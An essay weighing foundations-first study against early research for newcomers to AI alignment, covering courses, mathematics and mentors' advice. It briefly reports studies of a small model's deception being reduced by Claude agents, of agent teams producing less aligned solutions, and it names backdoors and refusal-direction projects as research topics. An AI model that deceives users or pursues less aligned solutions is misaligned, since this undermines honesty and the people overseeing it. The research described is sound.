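# Learning deep learning foundations first versus starting alignment research early

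## The choice a newcomer faces

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. Empirical alignment researchers train, probe and test existing models, while theorists prove theorems or argue from concepts. The field is young and was tiny until recently. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide 80,000 Hours wrote around 2023, estimated that about 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI (those that threaten humanity's future as a whole). No standard degree leads into the field. People come from software engineering, physics, mathematics and elsewhere, usually with only some of the skills they need, and they have to decide how to spend the months before they can contribute.

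Newcomers to alignment research get two conflicting pieces of advice. The foundations-first route is to complete a planned course of mathematics, programming and deep learning (the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers) before attempting any research. The research-early route is to learn a short list of basics, start small projects, and study other subjects when a project needs them, which is called just-in-time learning.

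### What the work consists of

A project often begins with something a model does wrong. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), one such fault was deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with roughly two billion adjustable numbers, or weights. The task was to find a method that makes the model deceive less. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, scored each method by the share of the "safety gap" it closed:

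share closed = (score with the method − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If the original model answers honestly in 60 cases out of 100 and the treated model in 90, the method has closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. But a good score is not conclusive. The method may have cut deception by making the model worse at everything, or it may work only on the questions in that benchmark (a fixed set of test items) or only on small models. The Anthropic team checked each possibility with tests of general ability, an audit named Petri that examines behaviour over several turns of conversation, and a repeat on a model 4.5 times larger. The best method passed all of these checks. Thinking of rival explanations and testing them is a large part of a researcher's skill.

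In this study, Claude agents did the research, making more than 150 attempts at the deception problem in one run and closing 82% of the gap. Anthropic also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours to devise methods, and Claude's best method on deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, so the comparison is a poor measure of who is the better researcher. Anthropic treats it as evidence for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

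Some projects don't involve training a model. In another 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers compared teams of AI agents with single agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned.

*What is it like doing AI safety work* summarizes how ten researchers described their working habits around 2022. On a day of empirical work, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, one reading, and one or two in conversation. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings three days a week and two days that the company tried to keep free of them. Some experiments needed data from paid contractors, so Saunders had to build an interface for them and check that they understood the task. For others the data already existed, and Saunders adjusted the algorithm and its settings until performance improved. Ethan Perez spent about a month deciding what to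 do for a project, one to six months building and running experiments, and a month writing up. Perez most enjoyed the daily cycle of writing something during the day, running it overnight, and looking at the result in the morning.

AI assistants now do much of that coding. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, a more recent account by a researcher who works mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, describes a good day in which the researcher writes down an idea, has an agent run the whole experiment on a rented processor, and comes back to read the report. Reviewing the agent's work now takes more of this researcher's time than anything else.

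### Where newcomers train

Many people enter through mentored programmes, courses or fellowships of weeks or months in which newcomers study or do research under experienced people. Four are prominent:

- BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course, taken in small groups over six days or six weeks.
- ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an in-person bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches machine learning engineering for safety work.
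- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time, remote projects of three months.
- MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a funded fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, depending on the cohort, in which fellows do research under a mentor in Berkeley or London.

Beginners take on much smaller projects than the Anthropic study. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* gives participants 25 hours to choose a project, complete it and publish a write-up. Past participants have repaired a software library for studying the inside of language models, and have replicated findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Replicating a paper means rebuilding its method and checking whether its results reappear. The 2026 posts on BlueDot Impact's blog include a replication of a study on whether language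 models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, and an audit of a benchmark for moral sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with whatever moral position the user takes. According to the audit's title, moral sycophancy is harder to measure than it looks.

### The layers of knowledge

Even a 25-hour project draws on several kinds of knowledge. Programming comes first in practice, usually in Python with the PyTorch library for building neural networks. 80,000 Hours ranks programming and basic, practical machine learning well above the mathematics in importance.

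Researchers use linear algebra more often than any other mathematics, because a neural network stores everything it processes as vectors (lists of numbers) and transforms them by multiplying them with matrices. The vectors inside a running network are called its activations. A linear probe, a common research tool, is a weighted sum of activations fitted to tell two cases apart, such as true and false statements.

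Probability and calculus enter through training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training penalises the model by a quantity known as the loss, which for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms the loss is 0 if p was 1, about 0.7 if p was one half, and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Calculus supplies the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and the training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

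new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Researchers also need probability to avoid mistaking noise for a real effect. A method might appear to raise honest answers from 60 in 100 to 66 in 100, with a fresh set of questions each time. Chance alone typically shifts such a difference by about seven points, so the method may have had no effect.

To understand how neural networks are trained, a researcher needs to know, besides the update rule, how to choose the step size, how to recognise a network that has memorised its examples, and what fine-tuning does (it continues training a finished model on new data, usually to change its behaviour). ARENA covers this material in its optional first week.

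The transformer is the design behind almost all current language models. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention copies information between positions in the text, and then a small network processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to that position's vector. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token. ARENA participants build one such transformer, GPT-2, themselves.

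The remaining layer is experimental method, which means choosing a question, setting up a fair comparison, and picking the next experiment by how much one would learn from its result. MAIA, the AI alignment student group at MIT, runs a course that spends weeks on the field itself before its closing session, *Week 8*, covers how to choose problems and rank experiments by the information they yield. The 80,000 Hours guide recommends courses and textbooks for learning programming, mathematics and machine learning, but recommends learning empirical research by working somewhere that does it well.

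### Contributors, leads and theorists

How much of each layer a person needs depends on the job. A research contributor mainly builds and runs experiments, and a research lead chooses the questions and directs the work. According to 80,000 Hours, contributors need to be very good programmers, whereas leads program less and need more theoretical understanding and more research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Most leads have a doctorate, which takes four to six years, and 80,000 Hours considers one close to the default for aspiring leads. But some contributors become leads without one, and at some large laboratories the two roles have become less distinct.

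Contributors also make some of the research decisions. Perez, who has mentored newcomers through MATS, gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight when judging a collaborator, according to Hughes and Perez's *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez gives another 20% to driving the direction of the project, which includes deciding which questions are worth answering and running the right version of an experiment the first time. Perez expects a good collaborator to stay on track with a one-hour weekly meeting and some messages in between.

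MATS expects applicants to its theory track to have serious mathematical maturity and fluency in formal reasoning, such as proofs or type theory. One project in the track is about when one learning system can justifiably trust another. According to its description, an applicant with deep philosophical skill but almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. For its empirical track, MATS looks for people whose main tool is machine learning engineering. MATS gives little weight to formal education in this track, and the track's past fellows range from undergraduates to senior industry researchers.

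The boundary between theoretical and empirical work is blurry. One MATS project, which builds mathematical theories of how trained networks go wrong, appears in both tracks and requires tools from statistical physics or dynamical systems. Still, ignoring the distinction probably leads to a good deal of bad advice. Theorists do their work with mathematics, so it makes little sense to tell them to skip it and start experimenting. The dispute over the two routes is mainly about people who want to do empirical work, and it is sharpest for those who want to start as contributors.

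### Two ends of a scale

Hardly anyone defends either route in its pure form. One of the firmest advocates of starting early is Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he tells readers to learn the minimum as fast as possible and then learn by doing research. That minimum still assumes basic Python and introductory machine learning, and it adds writing a simple transformer from scratch and coding four standard techniques. Nanda allows at most a month for this. Newcomers then spend two to four weeks on mini-projects of one to five days each, which are meant for learning, not publication.

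Others who favour a short preparation also include some mathematics. In an earlier guide to the same subfield, Nanda and Smith write that people wildly overestimate the skills they need, but the first core skill they list is a deep and intuitive grasp of linear algebra. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo considers first-year undergraduate mathematics enough to start deep learning research, and coding a much more important prerequisite.

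80,000 Hours leans towards learning the foundations first. It recommends a quantitative degree, or university courses in calculus, linear algebra and probability, followed by courses in machine learning, and says that building these skills may take several years. But in the same guide, it advises readers to find out what a role requires before spending hundreds of hours studying, because they will learn a huge amount on the job. ARENA falls between the two approaches. Its participants arrive with Python and some mathematics, write code in structured exercises from the start, and spend the last week on their own project.

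Nearly all of this advice covers the same subjects. The disagreement is about how much of each to learn before the first experiment, and whether to choose what to study after that from a syllabus or by what a project requires. A physicist who has never written a program and a software engineer who has forgotten calculus could both follow the research-early route and spend their first month on entirely different things.

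Where a particular newcomer should stand on the scale depends on several questions. What must a person know to learn something from an experiment, rather than just get numbers from it? How much can they learn by doing research, and do they learn the mathematics as effectively as the coding? What would they lose by preparing for another year, when AI agents already run experiments that junior researchers used to run? And how can someone studying alone, with no examiner and always another textbook to read, know when to switch to research?

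## The case for learning the foundations first

Around 2023, a newcomer to alignment asked on the forum LessWrong how much to learn in advance and how much to leave until a research problem required it. The newcomer worried about spending weeks on a topic that turned out to be trivial, but also about pursuing an approach that anyone with deeper knowledge of the subject would reject at once.

One person who replied, admitting a strong bias towards study, gave several of the main arguments for learning the foundations first. They argued that someone who studies a subject in order ends up with connected knowledge, learns how each result in a field leads to the next, and feels less pressure to hurry past difficult ideas. They granted that starting from a problem gives direct experience of research, saves time, and provides a context for everything one learns.

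### How one idea supports the next

Andrej Karpathy, who cofounded OpenAI and built an early deep learning course at Stanford, described teaching in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast as building a ramp on which each thing depends only on what came before it. Near the start of his own ramp is micrograd, a 100-line program that computes gradients. He thinks those lines are enough to understand how neural networks train, and that everything else is about efficiency.

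The program applies the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effects along a chain of steps. For example, a network might have a single weight of 2, an input of 3 and a correct answer of 5. It multiplies the weight by the input and predicts 6, so the error is 1. If the loss is the square of the error, it is also 1. A small change in the error changes the loss twice as much, and a small change in the weight changes the error three times as much, because the input is 3. The gradient is therefore 2 × 3 = 6. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves from 2 to 1.94, the prediction falls to 5.82, and the loss falls to about 0.67.

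A real network has many layers, so its gradients are products of many factors. If each of 20 layers halves the gradient, only about a millionth of it reaches the first layer, which then barely learns. A transformer layer only adds to its input, so its factor is one plus some other number, and the product is much less likely to vanish. A learner who knows the chain rule can work out why the addition is there, while one who starts with the transformer has to take it and many other details on trust.

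### Tools a beginner has not heard of

Just-in-time learning works only if the learner notices that something is missing. A researcher with thousands of activation vectors may want to find the few directions in which they vary most. Principal component analysis, a standard use of linear algebra, finds them, but someone who has never heard of it won't search for it. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues in his 2021 *Study Guide* that people may forget most of a subject after one or two exposures but still remember what to look up.

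This is a good argument for a quick tour of many subjects, but a much weaker one for mastering each of them. Wentworth himself recommends breadth over depth, because further study of any one topic has diminishing returns.

The LessWrong reply also warned that people who learn something only for their own project may mistake an unusual case for the normal one, and then fail to connect it with anything else. For example, a newcomer who first meets linear probes in a project on deception may come to think of a probe as a lie detector. A probe is an ordinary statistical classifier, and statistics students learn that such a classifier, given 200 examples of 2,000 numbers each, can separate almost any two groups, even groups assigned by coin toss.

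The same reply mentioned the opposite fault of knowing only the textbook examples. To avoid this, it suggested playing with new ideas while keeping in mind a "Hamming problem", the most important problem one could be working on. It ended by recommending a compromise, in which one learns linear algebra, probability and similar basics in their own right, but only remembers what each of the more conceptual theories is about in order to look it up later.

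### Basics and techniques age differently

Anyone who spends a year preparing will then work on models that didn't exist when they started. William Brown, who compiled an online handbook on generative AI, pointed out around 2024 that many key ideas in the field were no more than a year old. *Deep Learning*, the often-recommended textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, was then almost a decade old and covered language modelling only briefly, using an older type of network. Brown concluded that textbooks suit fields whose key ideas are more stable.

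The chain rule and matrix multiplication are unlikely to change, so Brown's complaint supports learning the mathematics from a textbook and current techniques elsewhere. It counts against a syllabus that teaches several older families of models before the one researchers now use.

### What the route involves

A guide from 2022 for people who want to become research engineers in AI safety borrows its structure from role-playing games. It has seven levels:

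| Level | Subject | Typical exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arguments about AI risk | Join a reading group and write a reflection on one topic |
| 2 | Software engineering | Solve basic problems in Python; learn version control and testing |
| 3 | Machine learning | Train a small network to recognise handwritten digits |
| 4 | Deep learning | Write the gradient calculation from scratch; do one to three projects of 10–20 hours |
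| 5 | Transformers | Write GPT-2 or a similar model, load the published weights and compare the results |
| 6 | Reimplementing papers | Rebuild the main contribution of at least five papers |
| 7 | Original experiments | Draw up at least five research questions, run experiments and share the results |

The author estimated at least 100 to 200 hours per level, or 700 to 1,400 in all. That is 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week, or four to eight months of full-time work. Original experiments come at the end, after at least 600 hours, but about half of the time goes into building and testing things. The author thought many engineers could read just the opening sections of the mathematics courses, since software now calculates gradients automatically.

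These hours are rough guesses. The author was a student who had not yet worked as a research engineer, and drew on other guides and conversations with people in the field. One reader objected to a suggestion that people should be able to reimplement a paper in 10 to 20 hours, because a DeepMind job posting had set the standard at a few hundred. The author replied that the number was mostly made up. The author also called the division into levels "kind of fake" and advised going back to earlier ones often. Now that researchers leave much of their coding to AI agents, the main reason to do these exercises is to understand what the code does.

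Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, wrote a deep learning curriculum for people who already know the basics and posted it in about mid-2022. The latest change recorded by Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, was around the end of 2023, so the curriculum predates the reasoning models and agents that many alignment researchers now study. Its nine topics, each with papers and exercises, are transformers, scaling laws (how performance improves with size, data and computing power), training at scale, optimisation, modelling objectives, reinforcement learning, alignment, interpretability and adversarial training. Hilton expected most newcomers to find it hard, especially without a mentor.

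One person who worked through the curriculum alone, with some experience of deep learning from competitions and a job, recorded the hours. Seven topics took about 134 hours, from 8 for interpretability to 36 for reinforcement learning. The learner skipped optimisation and modelling objectives, and did only half of training at scale because they lacked a machine with several processors. In the alignment exercise, the learner fine-tuned a language model on human preferences but could not get it to beat the original. The learner suspected that the model and the data were too small, but had no official solution to compare with and no way to be sure. They remarked that real research is probably like this, which I would not expect a lecture course to teach. ARENA, which the learner used for help with some topics, now offers more guided exercises on much of the same material.

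Wentworth's *Study Guide* is for theorists and is by far the longest of the three. It covers more than 20 subjects, not counting optional ones, including convex optimisation, causality, information theory, economics, biology and statistical mechanics. Machine learning is a single entry, for which Wentworth wants a course that builds as much as possible from scratch. He doesn't estimate how long the study would take, but he read three textbooks and took two courses for linear algebra alone, then took two more courses on linear systems.

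Yet Wentworth advises students to skip prerequisites often, keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind, and try each new tool on one of them. Nobody needs the whole list, which he calls "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that every subject adds some ideas and none is essential. He studied most of the subjects because he needed them for a problem he cared about. The longest syllabus in this field is therefore largely a record of just-in-time learning, and a newcomer who works through it from top to bottom is using a different method from his.

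One reader complained that nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time and recommended finding a mentor instead. Another came back four years later after studying roughly what was on it, and said it was very useful for modelling the world but that they didn't yet know whether it would help to improve the world.

### Jan Leike in 2018 and 2023

Long preparation was common advice in the 2010s, partly because alignment research was different then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a guide to the topics people could study to prepare to contribute to its research, which was mostly mathematics and assumed unlimited (though finite) computing power. Alex Turner began in early 2018 by reading textbooks from the MIRI guide, having forgotten most of the formal mathematics he once knew. By 2022, his work was mostly coding.

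In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, an empirical researcher then at DeepMind, advised a degree in computer science and mathematics, followed by a doctorate in machine learning. He said students choosing between a mathematics course and an applied one should take the mathematics, even if it seemed unrelated to their plans. They should move to safety research once they felt confident in their skills, which might be late in the doctorate or after it. He thought people often put too much emphasis on getting into safety quickly, and that those who tried to work independently early on tended not to succeed.

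But Leike also told students to start research early and publish at least one paper before applying for a doctorate. He required only modest mathematics for empirical work and left proving theorems to theorists. An empirical researcher, in his view, should know what an eigenvector is (a vector that a matrix scales without moving it off its line), know the central limit theorem (averages of many independent measurements roughly follow a bell curve), and be able to solve an integral.

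By August 2023, Leike was leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the team did not require a doctorate, and that people thinking of starting one might not have enough time left. "You should just go work on the problem now", he told them. He considered scientists and engineers suitable if, for example, they left their field and spent six months reimplementing machine learning papers.

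Leike had cut the preparation he recommended from most of a decade to about half a year, but he still wanted people who understood language models and could build and debug experiments, and he still told some rejected applicants to build skills elsewhere. He changed his advice mainly because he had become more worried about time and because the jobs were different, rather than because of how people learn. At DeepMind in 2018, research engineers did much of the implementation while researchers concentrated on concepts, and employers usually required a doctorate for a research post. At OpenAI in 2023, everyone on the team wrote code and ran experiments. Leike was also recruiting in both interviews, so his advice each time partly reflected whom his team wanted to hire.

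The case for depth is stronger for research leads, who have to judge ideas in areas where they have not run experiments. In 2018, Leike compared research to two neural networks trained against each other, one generating candidates and the other criticising them. By this analogy, a researcher with poor critical judgement lacks the critic needed to improve their ideas. This is a convincing reason for leads to know more than contributors, but it does not show that the knowledge must come before the first project, since a contributor can keep studying for years before becoming a lead.

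### How well the reasons hold for theory and for experiments

Another commenter in the LessWrong exchange, who had spent about a year preparing, recommended learning the obvious prerequisites (linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms), reading machine learning papers close to one's intended area, and picking up the rest as needed. The goal was to begin repeatedly posing and solving small problems, because the solutions give feedback. To this commenter, Wentworth's guide seemed like "too much background before contact with the problem."

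One person argued that some of the hardest steps in alignment theory are not mathematical. Suppose a theorist wants to make an AI system reliably conservative, in the sense of avoiding drastic actions. The theorist must first decide exactly what that property is, then how to formalise it or whether to give up on it. Textbooks on dynamical systems or economics may suggest ideas, but they don't teach anyone to make those decisions. Students in a mature field can learn the mathematics that has already proved useful, but alignment theory is not mature, so in principle any branch might matter. The person considered it perverse to study every branch before looking at the smaller problems that other researchers had already isolated, since some progress on those would narrow down what to learn.

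According to a third reply, the answer depends on the goal. Someone who wants a job at a large lab, for example, should find out what knowledge the hiring manager values and learn that.

*A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* (2022) shows how hard it is to choose what to study. Its author picked whatever sounded interesting from the MIRI and Wentworth lists, and recommends homotopy type theory, an abstract approach to the foundations of mathematics. The post also sensibly advises reading some concrete alignment results to find out what mathematics they use.

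Some theoretical work has firm prerequisites, and someone who cannot follow a proof can hardly start a project in it and learn the mathematics along the way. One theorist encourages people to attempt their own answers before reading anyone else's, but still wants them to study learning theory and algorithmic information theory before they propose new mathematical approaches to alignment. By early 2025, Gergely and Kōshin, from ALTER and Monastic Academy, had announced a course on this kind of mathematics. It runs for six weeks at four hours a week, assumes the proficiency of a university mathematics student, and covers only the first part of the subject.

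For a person who ends up doing experiments, the same mathematics can be a detour. In summer 2023, one aspiring researcher used a grant to take an online university course in the mathematics of machine learning. The course had about 40 recorded lectures, homework and exams, but only two programming projects, which took an hour or two each. It did make several concepts familiar when the student later skimmed a reinforcement learning paper for 40 minutes. The student earned an A but found the course quite difficult, and concluded that theoretical alignment was probably a poor fit. By mid-2024, the student was working through a programming curriculum to test their fit for empirical research instead.

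Another participant, who had developed language software, found the material too hard and dropped out. The student warns that people in this position may wrongly decide they are unsuited to alignment altogether, and suggests that most newcomers start with programming, simpler mathematics and deep learning. These are two people's experiences of one course, but they show that putting the most abstract material first can screen out people for lacking a skill their eventual job would not have required.

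For empirical work, the argument about connected knowledge supports learning only a short list of topics first. Researchers already know which mathematics they use most, so a newcomer can study linear algebra, probability, gradients and the transformer in order with little risk of waste. The worry about unknown tools justifies adding a broad survey. The worry about untypical examples seems less serious to me, because a second and third project will supply different ones unless the newcomer stays in one narrow area. Theorists need more depth, some of them before they can begin, but they can be much less sure that they are studying the right things.

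### Recent defences of the basics

The most prominent recent defence of understanding comes from Karpathy. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying in an April 2026 talk, "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." His point is narrower than it first appears. He felt he was becoming the bottleneck in his own work because he still had to know what was worth building and how to direct his agents.

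A month earlier, Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that Karpathy no longer wrote code. So Karpathy is defending the ability to understand a system, and his own habits suggest that an expert can direct one without typing the code. But he had programmed neural networks for well over a decade before he stopped, so his example doesn't show whether a beginner could gain the same understanding without ever writing code.

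Karpathy has also changed how he teaches the basics. In an interview that Sandro Paradžik published, he describes giving up on a video and a guide to a 200-line program because learners can ask an AI agent to explain the code in whatever way suits them. The program itself is still small and complete enough to understand from beginning to end.

Other educators defend a stricter order. A March 2026 post on the site that hosts *The (Free) Textbook I Wrote While Teaching The Most Advanced High School* describes how to complete a school year's material in much less than a year. The steps include mapping which topics depend on which, mastering each before advancing, and reviewing at intervals. The post's author has ties to Math Academy, which sells courses built on these principles. School mathematics also has an agreed sequence that alignment research lacks, so the method could work well for linear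 algebra without helping a student decide what to study after it.

Karpathy doesn't follow a strict order when he learns something himself. In the 2025 interview, he recommended alternating between introductory courses, which cover material that might be useful later, and learning on demand for a project that brings some reward. He also likes to explain new material to other people, because he often finds while explaining it that he hasn't understood it.

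## The case for starting research early

Many alignment mentors recommend something like Karpathy's alternation between courses and projects, but they want the first project to come much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists advice from three of them, Richard Ngo, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, among its favourites. They argue that experiments on language models require little theory at the start, and that people learn research mainly by doing it, so more study would not give them the skills they lack.

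### How much theory an experiment needs

People from physics or mathematics often expect to spend a long time on theory because their own subjects require it. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo argues that they don't realise how much shallower deep learning is. In a shallow field, few results depend on long chains of earlier ones. A physics student learns classical mechanics, then quantum mechanics, then quantum field theory, and may study for five years before understanding current papers in particle theory. To follow a paper on linear probes, a student needs to understand vectors, weighted sums and roughly how to fit the weights to data.

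Ngo asks for only first-year mathematics and cares more about coding. A newcomer who has forgotten what an eigenvector is can look it up in ten minutes, but at least in 2023, someone who could not program had no way to run experiments.

Ngo applies the same reasoning to alignment ideas. He thinks people can learn many of these while working, and that those who have already decided on a career in alignment should usually put experimental skill ahead of a reading course. He is wary of junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research", and says they should assume such work is useless until it leads to code or proofs, which they will have to write themselves. Like most mentors, he excludes alignment theory from the light prerequisites.

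Ngo also advises researchers to look hard for the core intuition behind a research direction, and warns that mathematics or complicated algorithms can hide the lack of one. Someone with a year of mathematics can run a published method long before they can tell whether the equations in the paper contribute anything. The field's shallowness is a good reason to start early, but people who do still have reason to keep studying.

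Ngo also does not advise most people to start alone. Alignment is short of mentors, and he thinks an inexperienced person's main priority should be to find the best one they can, even a professor or an industry researcher outside alignment. Those who try without a mentor should choose work where they can quickly find out whether they are right.

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* makes a similar case against long study. It claims that a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year, whereas a degree or the MIRI and Wentworth lists normally take several years. It still recommends learning linear algebra, differentiation, probability and basic machine learning "very well", and studying everything else as it comes up.

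One reader objected that important innovations tend to come from people with a wide and deep education, and that many of the field's best contributors have doctorates. The reader added that because nobody has solved alignment, being able to engage with existing research may not be worth much. This is a reasonable worry about the field as a whole, because people with the same six months of preparation will probably share some blind spots. But an individual newcomer needn't postpone a first experiment, since broad study can continue alongside research. The post includes the caveat that people can go too far the other way and never learn the relevant mathematics.

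### Learning by running experiments

Perez considers reading papers generally unimportant for highly experimental work, because researchers usually learn more from running their own experiments. Researchers should still read when they begin a project, to find out what others have done and collect practical tips, and again if a closely related paper appears during the project. They should also read more in areas with a lot of relevant earlier work, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Perez usually reads only the title, abstract and first figure of a paper on a neighbouring topic. A paper on the same question is rare and deserves a full reading, sometimes including the appendix.

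This advice follows from a more general aim, which is to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. With language models, a single message to a chatbot can sometimes tell a researcher as much as a training run. Perez recommends trying an idea by the cheapest method first:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models and improve the wording.
2. Add worked examples to the prompt.
3. Generate several answers to each question and keep the best.
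4. Fine-tune the model on examples.
5. Use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. This takes longest and needs the most complicated code.

This order also postpones most of the theory. A beginner needs no calculus to send 100 messages, and questions about step size only arise with fine-tuning, as does the need for a little probability. A model that has learned nothing gives each of two possible answers a probability of one half, so its loss is about 0.7. With four possible answers, the loss is about 1.4. If the loss on new examples stays above that level, the model is predicting worse than an even guess would. A newcomer who learns this during a project can use it right away to interpret the loss on their screen.

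Perez also believes that running many experiments often matters more than being clever or knowledgeable, because the fifth or twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works. After about six months of research, Perez was still bad at implementing ideas quickly, and credits practice for the later improvement. This is one person's recollection, but it is some evidence against the idea that successful mentors were good at this from the start.

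Perez wrote the advice on reading for experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability, and largely for people under Perez's own supervision. A supervisor who knows the literature can quickly tell a junior researcher that someone has already tried an idea. A person working alone has to find that out by reading or searching, so papers are more useful to them.

### Trying the work before studying for it

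BlueDot Impact also recommends starting with a project because it lets people find out whether they like the work. Its *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, written for graduates of its online course, recommends a project to most of those who can code. It advises the others to learn first to read code, write basic functions and loops, and debug a simple project on their own. Those who already can should find out what the work involves before devoting time to further study, and may be surprised by how much they can learn along the way. In a guide for software engineers, BlueDot Impact suggests setting aside 20 to 40 hours and predicts that they will learn more from trying than from months of deliberation.

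A week is short compared with a year of courses, and someone who discovers that they hate reading model outputs has saved the year. A bad week is harder to interpret, because the work may not suit the person or they may have spent most of the week trying to get a rented processor to run. A first project that is too hard can put people off alignment, just as a mathematics course that is too abstract can. BlueDot also runs its own project sprints, so it has some interest in recommending projects.

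Another reason for students not to study too much is that courses compete with research for time. *Advice for entering AI safety research* is by a student who once tried to take hard classes, get excellent grades and do great research at the same time, and failed. The post advises against difficult course loads and suggests using end-of-semester projects to try out research ideas.

### Nanda's three stages

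In September 2025, Neel Nanda turned this kind of advice into a timetable for mechanistic interpretability. He thinks the field is unusually easy to learn alone because experiments are quick and need only modest computing power.

| Stage | Length | Work | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most one month | A short list of mathematics, coding and techniques | When the month is over, even if the list is unfinished |
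| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks | Throwaway projects of one to five days | Gradually, as projects become more ambitious |
| Sprints | Open-ended | Projects of one to two weeks | After each sprint, unless the project is going very well |

Nanda means a full working month of about 200 hours. Someone with ten hours a week would need nearly five months, and Nanda accepts that part-time learners will take longer.

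The mathematics in the first stage is mainly linear algebra, with some probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus. Nanda tells readers not to bother with other branches unless they enjoy them. Besides the transformer and linear probes, they learn a software library for examining models and three other techniques:

- In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find out which of them change the answer.
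- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Beginners only need to use one, not train one.
- A researcher can also search for the texts that make one part of a model respond most strongly, and guess from them what that part does.

Nanda lets readers use as much help from documentation and AI assistants as they like when coding these techniques, but expects them to be able to explain the core of each to a friend. He suggests practising with small exercises, such as making a model's answers happier by changing its activations. He also recommends skimming many papers and studying at least one in full. He has often seen people with academic backgrounds spend months reading before writing any code, which he considers a mistake.

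This list is short, but 200 hours of study is still substantial, and it begins after basic Python and introductory machine learning. The seven-level guide from 2022 estimated at least 100 hours for each of those. By that estimate, a complete beginner would reach Nanda's first mini-project after about 400 hours, and the older guide's original experiments after at least 600. For beginners, the two routes differ less than their advocates' language suggests.

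Nanda's December 2022 guide, *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, gave each step criteria for success, and readers could skip any step whose criteria they already met. In the 2025 plan, he also puts a time limit on the whole stage and tells readers not to expect to feel finished.

In the second stage, a newcomer might complete anything from two five-day projects to 20 one-day ones. For example, Nanda suggests replicating the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, then applying the method to another model. Another suggestion is to rebuild probes that separate true from false statements and look for cases where they fail. Some projects start without a hypothesis, such as taking a model trained to keep a word secret and trying as many ways as possible to discover the word.

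Nanda considers it normal for a newcomer to have no plan for much of a project, as long as they keep learning. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should try a different approach, and after two or three dead ends they can choose another problem. They can also stop for half a day to study background, which is just-in-time learning on a very small scale. Once they have an explanation for what they see, they spend five minutes listing ways it could be false and turn the best of these into experiments. Each project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour to review what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made and what they would do differently. Someone studying alone has no teacher to mark their work, so they have to use the post-mortem to find their own errors.

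In the third stage, newcomers begin to choose their own questions and write up what they find. After each sprint they hold another post-mortem, then drop the project unless it seems truly promising. Nanda expects early ideas to be poor, and short sprints limit the time spent on each one. In six months of two-week sprints, a newcomer could try 13 ideas instead of one. Coding agents may shorten these trials further. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher quoted by Willison (2026), now uses Claude Code and a few days of computing time to find out whether a question is worth pursuing.

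Dropping projects by default also means losing some good questions, because not all of them yield results in the first two weeks and a beginner can't easily tell them from dead ends. Nanda also warns against changing ideas so often that one never learns how to get unstuck.

### Fast feedback first, research taste later

The order of the stages depends on how soon people find out whether they did something well. A programming error usually shows up within minutes or hours. People take days to learn whether they can explain a result clearly, and weeks to learn whether they chose the right experiment or should have abandoned the project. Feedback on research ideas is the slowest, since it can take months to discover that an idea was bad. Someone who fixes five bugs a day has 100 chances to improve in a month of 20 working days, while someone whose ideas take three months each has only four chances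 a year.

Nanda therefore tells beginners to practise the fast skills and mostly ignore research taste for now. This order also helps them learn more from failed experiments. When an experiment fails, either the idea or the code may be at fault, and beginners learn about the idea only if they can rule out the code. Practice at debugging helps them do that.

Beginners who can't yet choose a good research question can borrow one, most easily from a published paper. Replicating a paper and then extending it slightly requires little research taste, and beginners can check their code against the published result. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* recommends the same method and includes a tip from Ngo to start very simple, since a project that ends too soon is much better than one that gets stuck halfway.

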